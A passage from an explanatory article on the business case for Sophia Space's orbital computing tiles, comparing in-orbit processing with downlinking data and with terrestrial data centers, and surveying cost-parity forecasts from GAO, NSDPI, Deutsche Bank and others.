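Sophia Space's first products are for customers whose data is already in orbit. Their alternative is to send all of it to the ground, so a tile competes with the cost and delay of a radio or laser link. A satellite that collects a terabyte of images a day would need about 2.2 hours, or thirteen ten-minute passes over a ground station, to transmit them at 1 gigabit per second. If a tile picked out the useful 1 percent, sending it would take 80 seconds.

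The cost of launching a tile matters little in this market. At $1,500 per kilogram, a 5-kilogram tile costs $7,500 to launch, while the Nova satellite for the test flight starts at $6 million. Halving the tile's cooling mass would save about $1,100. Passive cooling is useful here mainly because it lets a customer add more processors than the satellite's own body could cool.

Some customers will pay extra for speed. The 2027 flight is meant to demonstrate real-time processing for business, government and defense users, w.media reports, and DeMillo has named the US missile defense program Golden Dome as a source of demand. Kepler Communications already sells computing in orbit to commercial and government partners, according to *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online* (Nichols, 2026). This makes the market more credible, but it also gives Sophia Space an established competitor.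 Faster links are another threat, because a 10-gigabit optical relay would send the same terabyte to the ground in about 13 minutes, and some customers would no longer need a processor in orbit.

GAO considers small data centers that process data collected in space closer to maturity than large ones for training AI. Turyshev also finds this kind of processing credible as an early use. NSDPI disagrees, calling AI training and large simulations the strongest near-term use because they can run in batches and tolerate delay. But training still needs fast links between processors, even if it can tolerate delay to the ground. NSDPI also says that the vacuum removes the cooling constraint on training, but later describes heat rejection as a critical challenge. In its conclusion, NSDPI is closer to GAO and expects gradual improvements in processing space data before full-scale orbital data centers.

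### Competing with data centers on Earth

Customers for general AI computing can choose a data center on the ground, and most will decide on price. Free sunlight gives orbit only a limited advantage. NSDPI puts electricity at 7 to 13 percent of a terrestrial data center's operating costs, so eliminating that bill can't offset a several-fold increase in other costs.

Forecasts of when computing in orbit will cost the same as on Earth depend mainly on Starship. Forethought said in May that orbital data centers could compete within three to five years if the rocket's development stayed on track. Deutsche Bank expects costs other than chips to be 1.2 times Earth's in 2029, with launch at $398 per kilogram, and 0.6 times in 2032, with launch at $170. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) put parity in the late 2030s in *To Boldly Go*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, but thought orbital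 data centers could become viable sooner. In NSDPI's calculation, parity requires launch at $30 per kilogram, which NSDPI calls ambitious by 2040, as well as cheaper satellites and far fewer failures.

Orbit could still attract some buyers before then. A company that can't get a grid connection or a building permit might pay more to start sooner, and NSDPI argues that governments might pay for computers that an attack on the ground couldn't reach. These buyers would be paying for speed or security, so their purchases would be little evidence of whether orbit can win ordinary customers.

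In a June commentary for Brookings, Lauren Tokos noted that orbital data centers featured prominently in SpaceX's stock market flotation despite having no clear technical proof, and called for regulators to examine such claims together. Tokos also cited a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. The patent application's 100-megawatt design has 360,000 square metres of radiator on the backs of its solar cells, so the area is a weaker objection to tiles than the cost of launching them.

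Alkalai doesn't expect Sophia Space to compete with terrestrial data centers for 10 or 20 years, a more cautious view than most of these forecasts. His caution is reasonable because Sophia Space will have to pay whatever SpaceX or another launch company charges, while SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost.
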